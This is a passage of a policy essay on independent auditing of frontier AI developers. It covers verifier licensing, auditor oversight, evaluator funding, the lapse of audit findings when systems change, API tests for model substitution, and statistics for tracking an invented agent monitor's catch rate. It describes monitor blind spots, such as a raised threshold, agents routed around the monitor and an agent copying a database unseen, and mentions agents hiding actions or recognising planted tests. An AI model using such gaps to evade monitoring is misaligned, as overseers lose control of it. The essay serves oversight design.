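Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, proposes that governments license private organisations, called verifiers, to check AI developers. The policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises and criticises the plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes. Developers could choose to be checked by a licensed verifier, and those that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian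 Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023, in which the private body could also penalise developers.

There is a reasonable case for this, since governments find it hard to hire enough AI experts and keep their tests up to date, while competing verifiers would have a reason to improve theirs. Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Freedman also told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's new laws on auditors and the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which Fathom helped draft, take a similar approach. OpenAI supports the part of the FRONTIER Act on verifiers, which could be a sign that the idea is practical or that developers don't expect it to trouble them much.

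Scholl, like Siegel-Singh, compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for ratings. The government had certified these agencies too. A strict agency would have lost customers at once, whereas the penalties for leniency came roughly a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

He expects AI verifiers to meet the government's minimum and otherwise compete on speed and price. Customers may not correct this, because some would prefer a system with fewer restrictions, and they don't bear all the harm it might do. He also doesn't think fines are a reliable deterrent, and gives the example of the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, who paid $745,000.

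Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to improve verifiers. This is only partly true. Auditors in Gujarat couldn't compete for particular plants, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A licensing body could assign verifiers at random and pay higher fees to those that find more of the defects planted to test them. Verifiers would then compete to find faults, though only the kinds that are planted.

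### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties, so an organisation might qualify to audit protection against hackers but not biological risks. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between developers and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

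One model for checking auditors is the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now* explains that PCAOB inspectors look at the firm as a whole, including its leadership, training and how it pays its partners, and examine individual audits in detail. They choose those audits by risk rather than at random.

An audit counts as deficient if the inspectors find serious gaps in the work behind the auditor's opinion. This doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on the accounting firm Deloitte. The table shows the share of deficient audits at the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), taken from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). It also shows the share of files with significant findings at Canadian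 firms, taken from Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four, United States | Firms inspected in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 34% |
| 2024 | 20% | 24% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

Two smaller American firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025.

The fall in deficient audits at the Big Four is very unlikely to be luck. Inspectors found 18 deficient audits of 64 at Ernst & Young in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a change by chance at 1 in 6,000 for Ernst & Young and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. It lists better auditing, a different inspection method and a different attitude at the regulator as possible causes.

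PCAOB staff describe the results as an improvement in audit quality across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. But Ellis (2026) reports that over the same period the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut under pressure from the Trump administration. The penalties it imposed fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Canadian figures also improved, but almost entirely a year earlier, so they don't settle whether the US results reflect better audits or changes at the regulator.

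Inspection results may also depend on which audits inspectors choose. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from a body that represents audit firms, warns that results may not be comparable between firms or years because inspectors focus on selected audits. Firms have an interest in making this argument when their results are bad, but it applies equally to good results.

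An oversight body for AI auditors would face the same doubts. To reduce them, it could select some audits for inspection at random and the rest by risk. The random sample would give a fair estimate of the quality of a firm's ordinary work. The body could also add a few files with known defects to its inspectors' workload without telling them. If the inspectors found fewer of these than before, a fall in the deficiency rate would be weaker evidence that audits had improved.

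Such a body would also have to decide what to publish. Under American law, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, as it notes in its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but their clients don't know about them for up to a year. AI systems change every few months, so a much shorter deadline would make sense for their auditors.

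### A small sector with few sources of money

All of these checks need more qualified auditors than there are now. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. In August 2026 it said it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, which builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. The developers they evaluate employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the sector is "not robust enough right now".

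With so few organisations, assigning auditors at random leaves few possible outcomes, and a third auditor with no ties to the first two may be hard to find. Larger firms could help. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. Faculty has a large parent company, but Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and thinks the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

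METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR therefore still depends on developers for access to the models it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. That rule would still allow flat fees, and an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Siegel-Singh's proposal that companies and governments pay into a common pool would address this better, as long as developers don't control who gets the money.

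Auditors can be biased for reasons other than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Such ties might make an auditor too quick to see danger, while dependence on a developer's money would tend to have the opposite effect. An oversight body should not count on these biases cancelling out, but it could test for both by giving auditors a mix of sound records and records with planted defects. An auditor who is too lenient will miss many of the defects, and one who is too alarmed will report faults in the sound records.

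## How long an audit conclusion stays valid when the system changes

Readers of a safety audit mostly want to know about the system in use today, which the developer may have changed since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A financial auditor, by contrast, reports on a year that is over, so nothing the company does afterwards can make the opinion on those accounts wrong.

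### What can change

A new model is the most visible change, but it is one of many. At the invented developer, any of the following could undermine a finding about the monitor:

| What changes | Invented example | Finding at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The agents get another round of training | Whether the planted incidents resemble what agents now do |
| Serving software | The monitor runs on a compressed copy of its model to save money | Catch rate |
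| System prompt (a model's standing instructions) | An engineer shortens the monitor's instructions | Catch rate, false alarms |
| Filters | Staff raise the score at which the monitor flags an action | Catch rate |
| Tools | Agents can now send email outside the company | Coverage, catch rate |
| Routing | Some agents move to servers that the monitor doesn't see | Coverage |
| Permissions | Agents gain write access to the customer database | The harm a missed action could do |
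| Staff | Two weekend reviewers leave | Time from alert to review |
| Use | Agents that wrote code now run training jobs | Nearly everything |

Outsiders would notice few of these changes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model produced an answer, lists changes that save a provider money but that a customer can't detect from the text when they affect only a few requests. They include a compressed model, a cheaper system prompt and a smaller budget for reasoning.

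A finding can also go out of date when the developer changes nothing, for example because someone publishes a new way to fool monitors. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft AI verification specification that went back to committee in October 2025, gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers tested them among human drivers, but as more cars drive themselves, traffic no longer resembles the test conditions.

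### How one setting can undo a finding

Changes to the system around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the X platform received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Changing the system prompt does not change the weights, so an auditor who checked only the weights would not have detected these changes.

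Suppose the invented monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags anything that scores 60 or more. In the audit it flagged 184 of 200 planted incidents, or 92%. Reviewers then complain about a thousand false alarms a month, so an engineer raises the threshold to 70, which halves the false alarms. But 22 of the planted incidents had scored between 60 and 69, so the monitor would now flag only 162 of the 200, or 81%. With coverage at 95%, it would flag about 77% of all unauthorised attempts, down from 87%.

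The engineer changed only one number, for a sensible reason, and the model is identical. An auditor who had kept the scores could calculate the new catch rate in a minute, but only if someone told them about the change. Engineers use the term "configuration drift" for a running system's gradual departure from its approved settings.

### Four months at OpenAI

Imagine that an auditor had signed a report on OpenAI at the end of May 2026, with the next one due a year later. The following months would have gone like this:

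- **June.** METR published its evaluation of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **July.** Models under internal test broke into Hugging Face.
- **August.** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that its coming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework and had made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, at a cost of roughly 20% more computing.
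- **September.** OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

By the end of September, OpenAI had a new flagship model and new monitoring, and it was rewriting the document an auditor would have used for many of the criteria. The May report would still have been a fair account of the system as it was in May, but a customer relying on it in October would have known little about the system they were using, with the next report still eight months away.

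OpenAI made several of these changes to improve safety. Changes meant to improve safety can still make an audit conclusion out of date, so it is awkward to count every change against the company.

### Writing the conditions into the conclusion

Auditors can make this problem visible by stating what a conclusion depends on. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name its conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way the developer deploys the system. They also want it to state which changes would require a new evaluation. For the monitor, the auditor could do this in four steps:

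1. State the finding with its dates: "In March, the monitor flagged 92% of the planted incidents it received."
2. List the facts that would make the finding unreliable if they changed.
3. Record the current value of each fact and how someone will check it.
4. State what happens to the conclusion when a value moves.

The result might look like this:

| Condition | Value at the audit | Who or what checks it | If it fails |
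|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging threshold | 60 or lower | Software compares the live settings every hour | Recalculate from the stored scores |
| Share of agent activity covered | At least 95% | Independent network records | Suspend the finding |
| Tools available to agents | 14 listed tools | Software compares the list every day | Test the new tool |
| Model behind the agents | One named version | Release log | Suspend the finding |
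| Alerts reviewed within four hours | At least 95%, weekends included | Weekly count | Investigate |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, already contains part of this idea. It requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer writes this list and may overlook the condition that eventually invalidates the justification, so an outside auditor could add to it.

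A certificate with conditions attached can lapse on its own. In what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, someone keeps the record of conditions current, and a material change flags or downgrades the certificate until an auditor has reviewed it. They note that certified organisations in information security must likewise maintain their controls continuously, and aviation companies must apply to amend their approval when a change means they no longer meet its requirements. They also suggest a public tracker showing each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, updated as material changes occur.

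Voiding a certificate automatically whenever the system changes could discourage repairs. A developer that finds a hole in its monitor should close it at once, even if the repair voids a certificate that customers rely on. The rules could let developers make urgent repairs first and give the auditor, say, ten working days to test them. The certificate would be marked "under review" in the meantime, so readers would know that the system had changed without assuming that its safety measures had failed.

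### Is the deployed system the one the auditor examined?

Conditions on an audit conclusion are useful only if someone can tell when they fail. An auditor with internal access can compute a hash of the weights, prompts and filter settings. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Comparing hashes later shows whether the files have changed, but not whether the change is important or whether the live system runs those files.

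People without internal access have to compare outputs. They collect answers from the system at the time of the audit, collect answers to the same prompts later, and calculate how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed. Researchers developed many of these tests to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly run a cheaper one. Such substitution seems fairly common, since *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their outputs differed from the reference.

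The most sensitive of the recent tests uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a single letter, "x", and compare the average probabilities on two dates. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method could detect as little as one step of extra training. Overall, a changed model looked more different than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the necessary probabilities.

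They also monitored 189 live services for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes over a combined 4.1 years of tracking, or about two per service per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of the answers, plus a copy of the claimed model for the tester to run. It looks for services that send some of their requests to a different model:

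1. The tester calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it.
2. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the answers together, so the tester corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch.
3. The tester counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Too many of them set off an alarm.

With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services. When another model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release from the same model family, the test never detected it at that share, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter of the answers. A developer that quietly kept an older version running would be a similar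 case, so a pass is weakest as evidence when the two versions are most alike.

System prompts can cause a different kind of error, in which a test reports that the model has changed when it hasn't. Wang and colleagues offer a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and record which it picks. This test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When a provider added its own system prompt to the right model, the test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two older tests. The older tests also distinguished all 630 pairs, but when *API-TAIL* compared them on substitutions affecting 10% of traffic, they detected none. Their error rates evidently depend heavily on how much of the traffic changes and which settings the tester counts as legitimate.

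The low sensitivity to system prompts helps a tester check whether a provider swapped the model, but it is also a drawback for an audit because the auditor needs to know about the prompt. Two approaches cover more of the configuration, though both need the developer's cooperation. In *DiFR* (2025), the checker reruns the provider's inputs with the weights, numerical precision and sampling settings fully specified, and looks for differences too large to be numerical noise. Under *FlashProve-Next*, the provider would commit in advance to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then prove that each answer came from them.

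None of these methods checks the whole safeguard. The next table compares them with incidents planted in live agent traffic:

| Change at the invented developer | File hash | Next-word probabilities | Tool choices | Planted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model in the monitor | Yes | Very likely | Very likely | Only if the catch rate moves |
| New prompt for the monitor | Yes, if the hash covers it | Probably | Often not | Only if the catch rate moves |
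| New flagging threshold | Yes, if the hash covers it | No | No | Yes, if the effect is large |
| Agents routed around the monitor | Probably not | No | No | Yes, if the incidents use that route |
| Fewer weekend reviewers | No | No | No | Only if someone follows the alert to the end |

Frequent testing also produces many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 a year. The auditor could demand much stronger evidence before acting, or repeat the test after each alarm, but either approach would miss some real changes or detect them later.

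A pass does not prove that the system is unchanged either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that one comparison, which found no difference between a reseller's answers and the official model's, covers only the samples tested. A provider might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary use.

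### How often to look

Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how fast the thing being checked changes. Safety culture and incident response change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year may be enough. Each training run, release or incident can trigger its own review. Settings and user behaviour can change at any time, so they need automated monitoring.

A simple model gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose that material changes come at random times and that each one ends the validity of the latest audit until the next. If there are on average m changes between audits, the share of time covered by a valid conclusion is:

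share = (1 − e⁻ᵐ) / m

| Material changes a year | Annual audit | Quarterly audit | Monthly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 85% |
| 12 | 8% | 32% | 63% |

A developer that makes four material changes a year and is audited annually would have a valid conclusion for about three months of the year. At twelve changes a year, even monthly audits would leave more than a third of the year uncovered. The model overstates coverage under every schedule because it assumes that an audit takes no time.

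Reviews triggered by changes to the system would close more of the gap. Besides continuous assessment, Charnock and colleagues want targeted investigations, like the one after the Hugging Face breach, following serious incidents or material changes. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, they accept periodic visits with follow-up after such events as an interim measure.

Automated checks of the monitor could include ten planted incidents a day. At a catch rate of 92%, the monitor would typically miss five or six of the 70 incidents a week. Suppose the software alerts the auditor when the monitor misses 11 or more in a week. Chance alone would cause this in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the catch rate fell to 81%, as it did after the engineer raised the threshold, the software would send an alert in about 80% of weeks. The auditor would probably get an alert within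 a fortnight, even if nobody reported the change.

### Which changes call for new tests?

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that, while financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, there is no consensus yet on what should trigger re-certification of an AI system, such as how much its capabilities must change. They call for work on a shared definition and on automated monitoring.

The EU code gives the most detailed list. Under the Commission's chapter, a developer has to update its report on a model, and repeat the full risk assessment behind it, if something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Examples include:

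- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about
- the model's abilities or tendencies change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one
- new findings cast doubt on the earlier tests

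If the developer makes the change deliberately and releases it to the market, it must finish the new assessment before the release. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to a reference model. Every twelve months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern, the developer must also assess whether its safety framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework.

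The weak point is that the chapter doesn't say how large a change "materially" implies. A safeguard becoming materially less effective is one ground for reassessing the framework, so raising the monitor's threshold to 70 could count. But a developer that never measured the effect might not realise this. The developer also does these assessments itself, so an outside auditor would still have to decide which parts to check.

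The companies' own frameworks use a mix of triggering events and regular schedules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was rewriting in August, covers new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment Anthropic introduced earlier in the year to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind promises outside evaluations "as appropriate" but doesn't specify what would trigger them.

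All three companies have used numerical triggers. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set its triggers at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. These triggers are easy to audit, but changing the monitor's threshold would not set them off because it requires no training.

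### How other fields sort changes

Many governments recognise security certificates issued under the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as smart cards and firewalls. When the maker changes a certified product, it writes an impact analysis listing each change and its effect on the security claims. If the certifier agrees that the changes are minor, the certificate can cover the new version without another full evaluation. After a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again and reuses whatever earlier work still applies.

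An AI developer could write the same kind of analysis, with an outside auditor making the decision. This would work fairly well for changes to thresholds, routing and permissions, because engineers can usually trace what these affect, but it would work badly for retraining. A smart card's maker can show that a change to one part of the software doesn't affect the encryption, but a round of training can alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can yet list the behaviours that stay the same.

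The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, describing the intended changes, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks to expect. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

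Auditors could approve routine changes to a safeguard in this way. They might let the monitor's developer move the threshold within a range, provided that the monitor still catches more than 90% of a secret set of incidents. But developers can't plan changes to a general-purpose model as they can for a medical device. A medical device has a defined use, such as finding strokes on brain scans, and doctors can often establish the right answers, while a general-purpose model may develop new abilities that surprise the people who trained it.

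Auditors of cloud services and payroll firms deal with change by reporting on a period of time. In SOC 2 reports, a Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor samples records from the whole period and lists the exceptions.

This approach suits the human parts of a safeguard. A report on a whole year can show that staff review alerts promptly at weekends in August, which a report on one day in March can't. It still covers only the past, though. Customers often receive a "bridge letter" for the months since the period ended, but the company's management writes it and the auditor doesn't vouch for it. An average over the period can also hide a change. A monitor that catches 92% of incidents for ten months and 60% for two averages about 87%, though it never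 performs at that level. A period report on an AI safeguard should therefore give separate figures before and after each material change.

### Three changes at the invented developer

Some months after the audit, the invented developer plans to lower the monitor's threshold from 60 to 57, give its agents a tool for sending email outside the company, and move the agents to a more capable model. An auditor could sort the changes like this:

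| Change | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 60 to 57 | No action beyond a log entry | The monitor will flag everything it flagged before, and perhaps more |
| Email tool | Partial re-test | The agents can now do harm in a way that the audit never tested |
| New model for the agents | Full re-audit | The earlier incidents may no longer resemble what the agents would do |

The first decision holds only if staff still review 95% of alerts within four hours. The software should check this, because a lower threshold will bring more false alarms. Raising the threshold to 70 would make the finding of 92% lapse at once, without a test, because the auditor already knows from the stored scores that the catch rate would fall to 81%.

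For the email tool, the auditor first checks whether the monitor has access to the emails. If it doesn't, and email grows to a tenth of agent activity, coverage falls from 95% to about 86%. The auditor then plants incidents that use the tool, such as an agent sending confidential files to an outside address. A re-test with fewer incidents needs a stricter pass mark. Under the same assumptions that gave a pass mark of 94.1% for 400 incidents, the monitor would have to flag at least 96 of 100 to show that it meets the 90% requirement for this tool. The auditor doesn't need to repeat the rest of the audit unless the tool also opens a route around other controls.

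The new model affects far more, because it may hide its actions better, recognise planted incidents as tests, or find uses for old permissions that its predecessor never tried. The auditor should therefore retest the monitor's design and coverage, including by trying to get past it with the new model. Even a full re-audit can reuse some earlier work, such as findings about who is responsible for alerts. If the developer put a new model in the monitor and left the agents unchanged, the auditor could do a partial retest, mostly replaying the earlier incidents and adding some new ones.

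It also matters who classifies changes, because the developer hears about each one first and will want to call it minor. Anthropic's log of changes to its own policy is a useful small-scale precedent. In April 2026, Anthropic described two revisions as minor, published what had changed and gave its reasons, so readers could disagree. A developer could keep a similar log of changes to its safeguards, and the auditor could check a random sample of the entries marked "no action".

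### Can small changes add up?

A developer could follow such a scheme faithfully and still end up with a much weaker monitor. Suppose the rule requires a re-test whenever a change lowers the catch rate by two points or more. Each month, an engineer makes a change that lowers it by half a point. No single change triggers a re-test, but after a year the catch rate has fallen from 92% to 86%.

Comparing each new version with the one the auditor examined, instead of with last month's version, would help. The FDA similarly advises device makers to compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared and to consider the changes together. With this comparison, the developer would reach the two-point limit in the fourth month. This assumes that someone can measure the losses. Even a test with 400 incidents has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from sampling alone, so a half-point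 monthly loss is far too small to detect in a single test.

The ten daily incidents would gradually reveal the decline, since over six months they add up to about 1,800, which reduces the sampling error to roughly 0.6 points. A fixed deadline, like the EU code's six months, protects against whatever the daily incidents miss. For the invented developer, the rule could require a partial re-test after ten logged changes or six months, whichever comes first, even if every change looked harmless.

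Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a monitor checks an agent's work every 20 commands. To save computing power, one team at the developer has the monitor read only the last 50 commands at each check, which is harmless because every command still gets read. Later, another team lets agents run 200 commands between checks, which would also have been harmless if the monitor still read everything. With both changes, an agent can copy a database in its first 100 commands and fill the rest with routine work, and the monitor never reads the commands that copied it. An impact analysis of either change could miss this if its author didn't know about the other. A planted incident in live traffic would reveal the problem only if the theft came early in a long batch, so whoever designs the incidents should read the whole change log first.

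## How to tell real change from audit variation between rounds

In the first audit, the invented monitor flagged 372 of 400 planted incidents, or 93%. A year later it flags 352 of 400, or 88%. The developer's board wants to know whether the monitor has got worse, but at least four things may have changed between the two rounds:

- **The system.** Engineers may have altered the monitor, or the agents may hide their actions better.
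- **The test.** The auditor may have written new incidents that are harder to spot.
- **The criteria.** An alert that arrives after the agent has finished may no longer count as a catch.
- **The auditor.** A different firm may have done the work, with its own habits of set-up and scoring.

Any of these could account for the whole 5 points. They can also offset each other, so a monitor that became 8 points worse but faced incidents that were 3 points easier would still score 88%.

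### One auditor or two

If the same auditor uses the same method in both rounds, a stable bias cancels out when the results are compared. For example, if the auditor's incidents are easy enough to raise every result by 3 points, results of 93% and 88% correspond to true rates of 90% and 85%, and the difference is 5 points in both cases.

Sampling error is the only remaining source of audit variation. The standard error of the difference is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or about 2.1 points. The fall from 93% to 88% is 2.4 times that, which is above the usual threshold of about 2.

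If different auditors run the two rounds, each auditor adds variation with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the figure assumed earlier for differences in set-up and scoring. The standard error becomes √(2.1² + 2.0² + 2.0²), or about 3.5 points, and the fall is only 1.4 times that.

| | Same auditor, same method | Different auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
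| Fall divided by standard error | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| How often an unchanged monitor would show a difference this large | Under 2% of the time | About 15% of the time |
| Smallest difference that stands out | About 4 points | About 7 points |
| Chance of noticing a true 5-point fall | About 68% | About 30% |

If different auditors ran the two rounds, reporting only "no significant change" would be misleading. The 95% interval runs from a 2-point improvement to a 12-point fall, so the monitor may well have become much worse.

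Staff keep approving the agents' steps either way, because 88% is below the pass mark. The board needs to know about the change to decide whether engineers should look for something that broke during the year.

Rules like Gujarat's three-year limit are meant to protect auditors' independence by keeping them from growing too close to a client, but rotating auditors makes a moderate decline harder to see.

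Keeping the same auditor isn't a safe alternative, because the calculation assumes the auditor's bias is stable, and a long relationship can change it. An auditor who becomes 2 points more lenient each year would report a steady 93% for a monitor that loses 2 points a year. The same firm may also send different people. It therefore seems better to rotate auditors and keep the test as constant as possible by passing on the code, settings and scoring rules.

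### Keep the old version and test it again

The developer can keep a working copy of last year's monitor, and the new auditor can run the same 400 incidents through both versions. The results might look like this:

| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version flags** | 340 | 28 |
| **Old version misses** | 12 | 20 |

The old version flags 368 incidents (92%) and the new one 352 (88%). The evidence of a change comes from the 40 incidents on which they disagree, 28 flagged only by the old version and 12 only by the new. If the versions were equally good, those 40 would tend to split evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The new auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the monitor got worse, without relying on the previous auditor's figure.

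The two auditors' tests also seem to have been about equally hard, since one measured 93% for the old version and the other 92%. About 4 of the 5 points seem to come from the monitor.

If the agents have changed as well, the auditor should test both monitors on incidents from both generations of agents. If the new monitor does as well as the old one on the old agents' incidents, and both do worse on the new agents' incidents, the monitor's job has become harder but the monitor hasn't deteriorated. The developer still has to fix the problem, but restoring last year's settings won't fix it.

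The main burden is engineering work, because the developer has to preserve the monitor's model, prompts, filters and threshold, along with the software they need to run. METR's experience shows how quickly old versions become unusable. When METR introduced a new set of tasks for measuring models' time horizons in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer publicly available, others would have needed significant changes to the software around them, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Using its old testing software, METR ran two models on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them. An auditor could likewise test the current monitor on next year's incidents while it is still running.

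An auditor can't rerun last year's human work, such as weekend alert reviews. Instead, the auditor can mix alert records from both years, hide the dates and grade them all by one standard. This removes differences between the two auditors' judgments, provided that staff kept equally good records in both years.

### Keep a secret set of common items

Examiners who want to compare students from different years sometimes repeat a few questions. An auditor can do the same with planted incidents.

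Sealing some of the incidents shows whether the developer has learned to catch the others. Suppose the first auditor had written 600 incidents, used a random 400 and sealed the other 200. The second auditor's 400 incidents consist of 200 used ones and the 200 sealed ones:

| Incidents in the second round | Flagged | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 used before | 188 | 94% |
| 200 sealed until now | 164 | 82% |
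| All 400 | 352 | 88% |

Because the sealed incidents were chosen at random, the two sets should be about equally hard. The 12-point gap is almost four times its standard error, so the monitor has probably learned the reused incidents. On the sealed set, the catch rate fell 11 points, from 93% to 82%, and the reused incidents hid more than half of that decline.

This can happen without cheating, because the monitor's logs contain every incident it has processed and engineers may use those logs to improve it. Testing an isolated copy and giving the auditor control of the logs would reduce the risk.

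Without random selection, a leak is much harder to identify. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving them out cuts the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for the drop. Those tasks came from a public set of machine learning tasks that reward optimisation, which the model seems especially good at. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a result. That seems plausible, but the public and private tasks differ in kind, so the comparison can't rule out a leak.

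Common items can also become too easy. If every version of the monitor catches 150 of the 200 reused incidents, only the other 50 can show a decline. METR has this problem with its tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set nearly saturated, and its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

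Auditors can replace some of the incidents each round, but they have to keep enough old ones for comparison and write more incidents than they immediately need. Someone must also hold the sealed set from one auditor to the next, and an oversight body would be a better choice than the developer.

### Let two auditors overlap for one round

When one auditor replaces another, both can test the new monitor that year. Suppose the outgoing auditor reports 90% and the incoming one 88%. The outgoing auditor's result fell from 93% to 90%, which is within sampling error. The incoming auditor's 88% becomes the baseline for next year's comparison.

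Here the overlap makes the board less sure that the monitor got worse. A reader who saw only the 93% and the 88% might have attributed the whole difference to the monitor, though part of it comes from the change of auditor.

Each handover requires one extra audit and takes up more of the developer's time. With a handover every three years, the developer would pay for four audits instead of three. The overlap also fails if the auditors discuss their findings before submitting their results.

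Overlaps are less useful over long periods because sampling errors accumulate. If auditors changed every year, a three-year comparison would add three differences, each with a standard error of about 2.1 points. The combined standard error would be √3 × 2.1, or about 3.6 points, no better than comparing the first auditor's first result directly with the last auditor's last. Auditors can limit this by staying for several rounds or planting more incidents in the handover year.

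### Publish results under the old and new methods

Sometimes an auditor has a good reason to change the test. In its January 2026 update, METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. Some of the results changed considerably:

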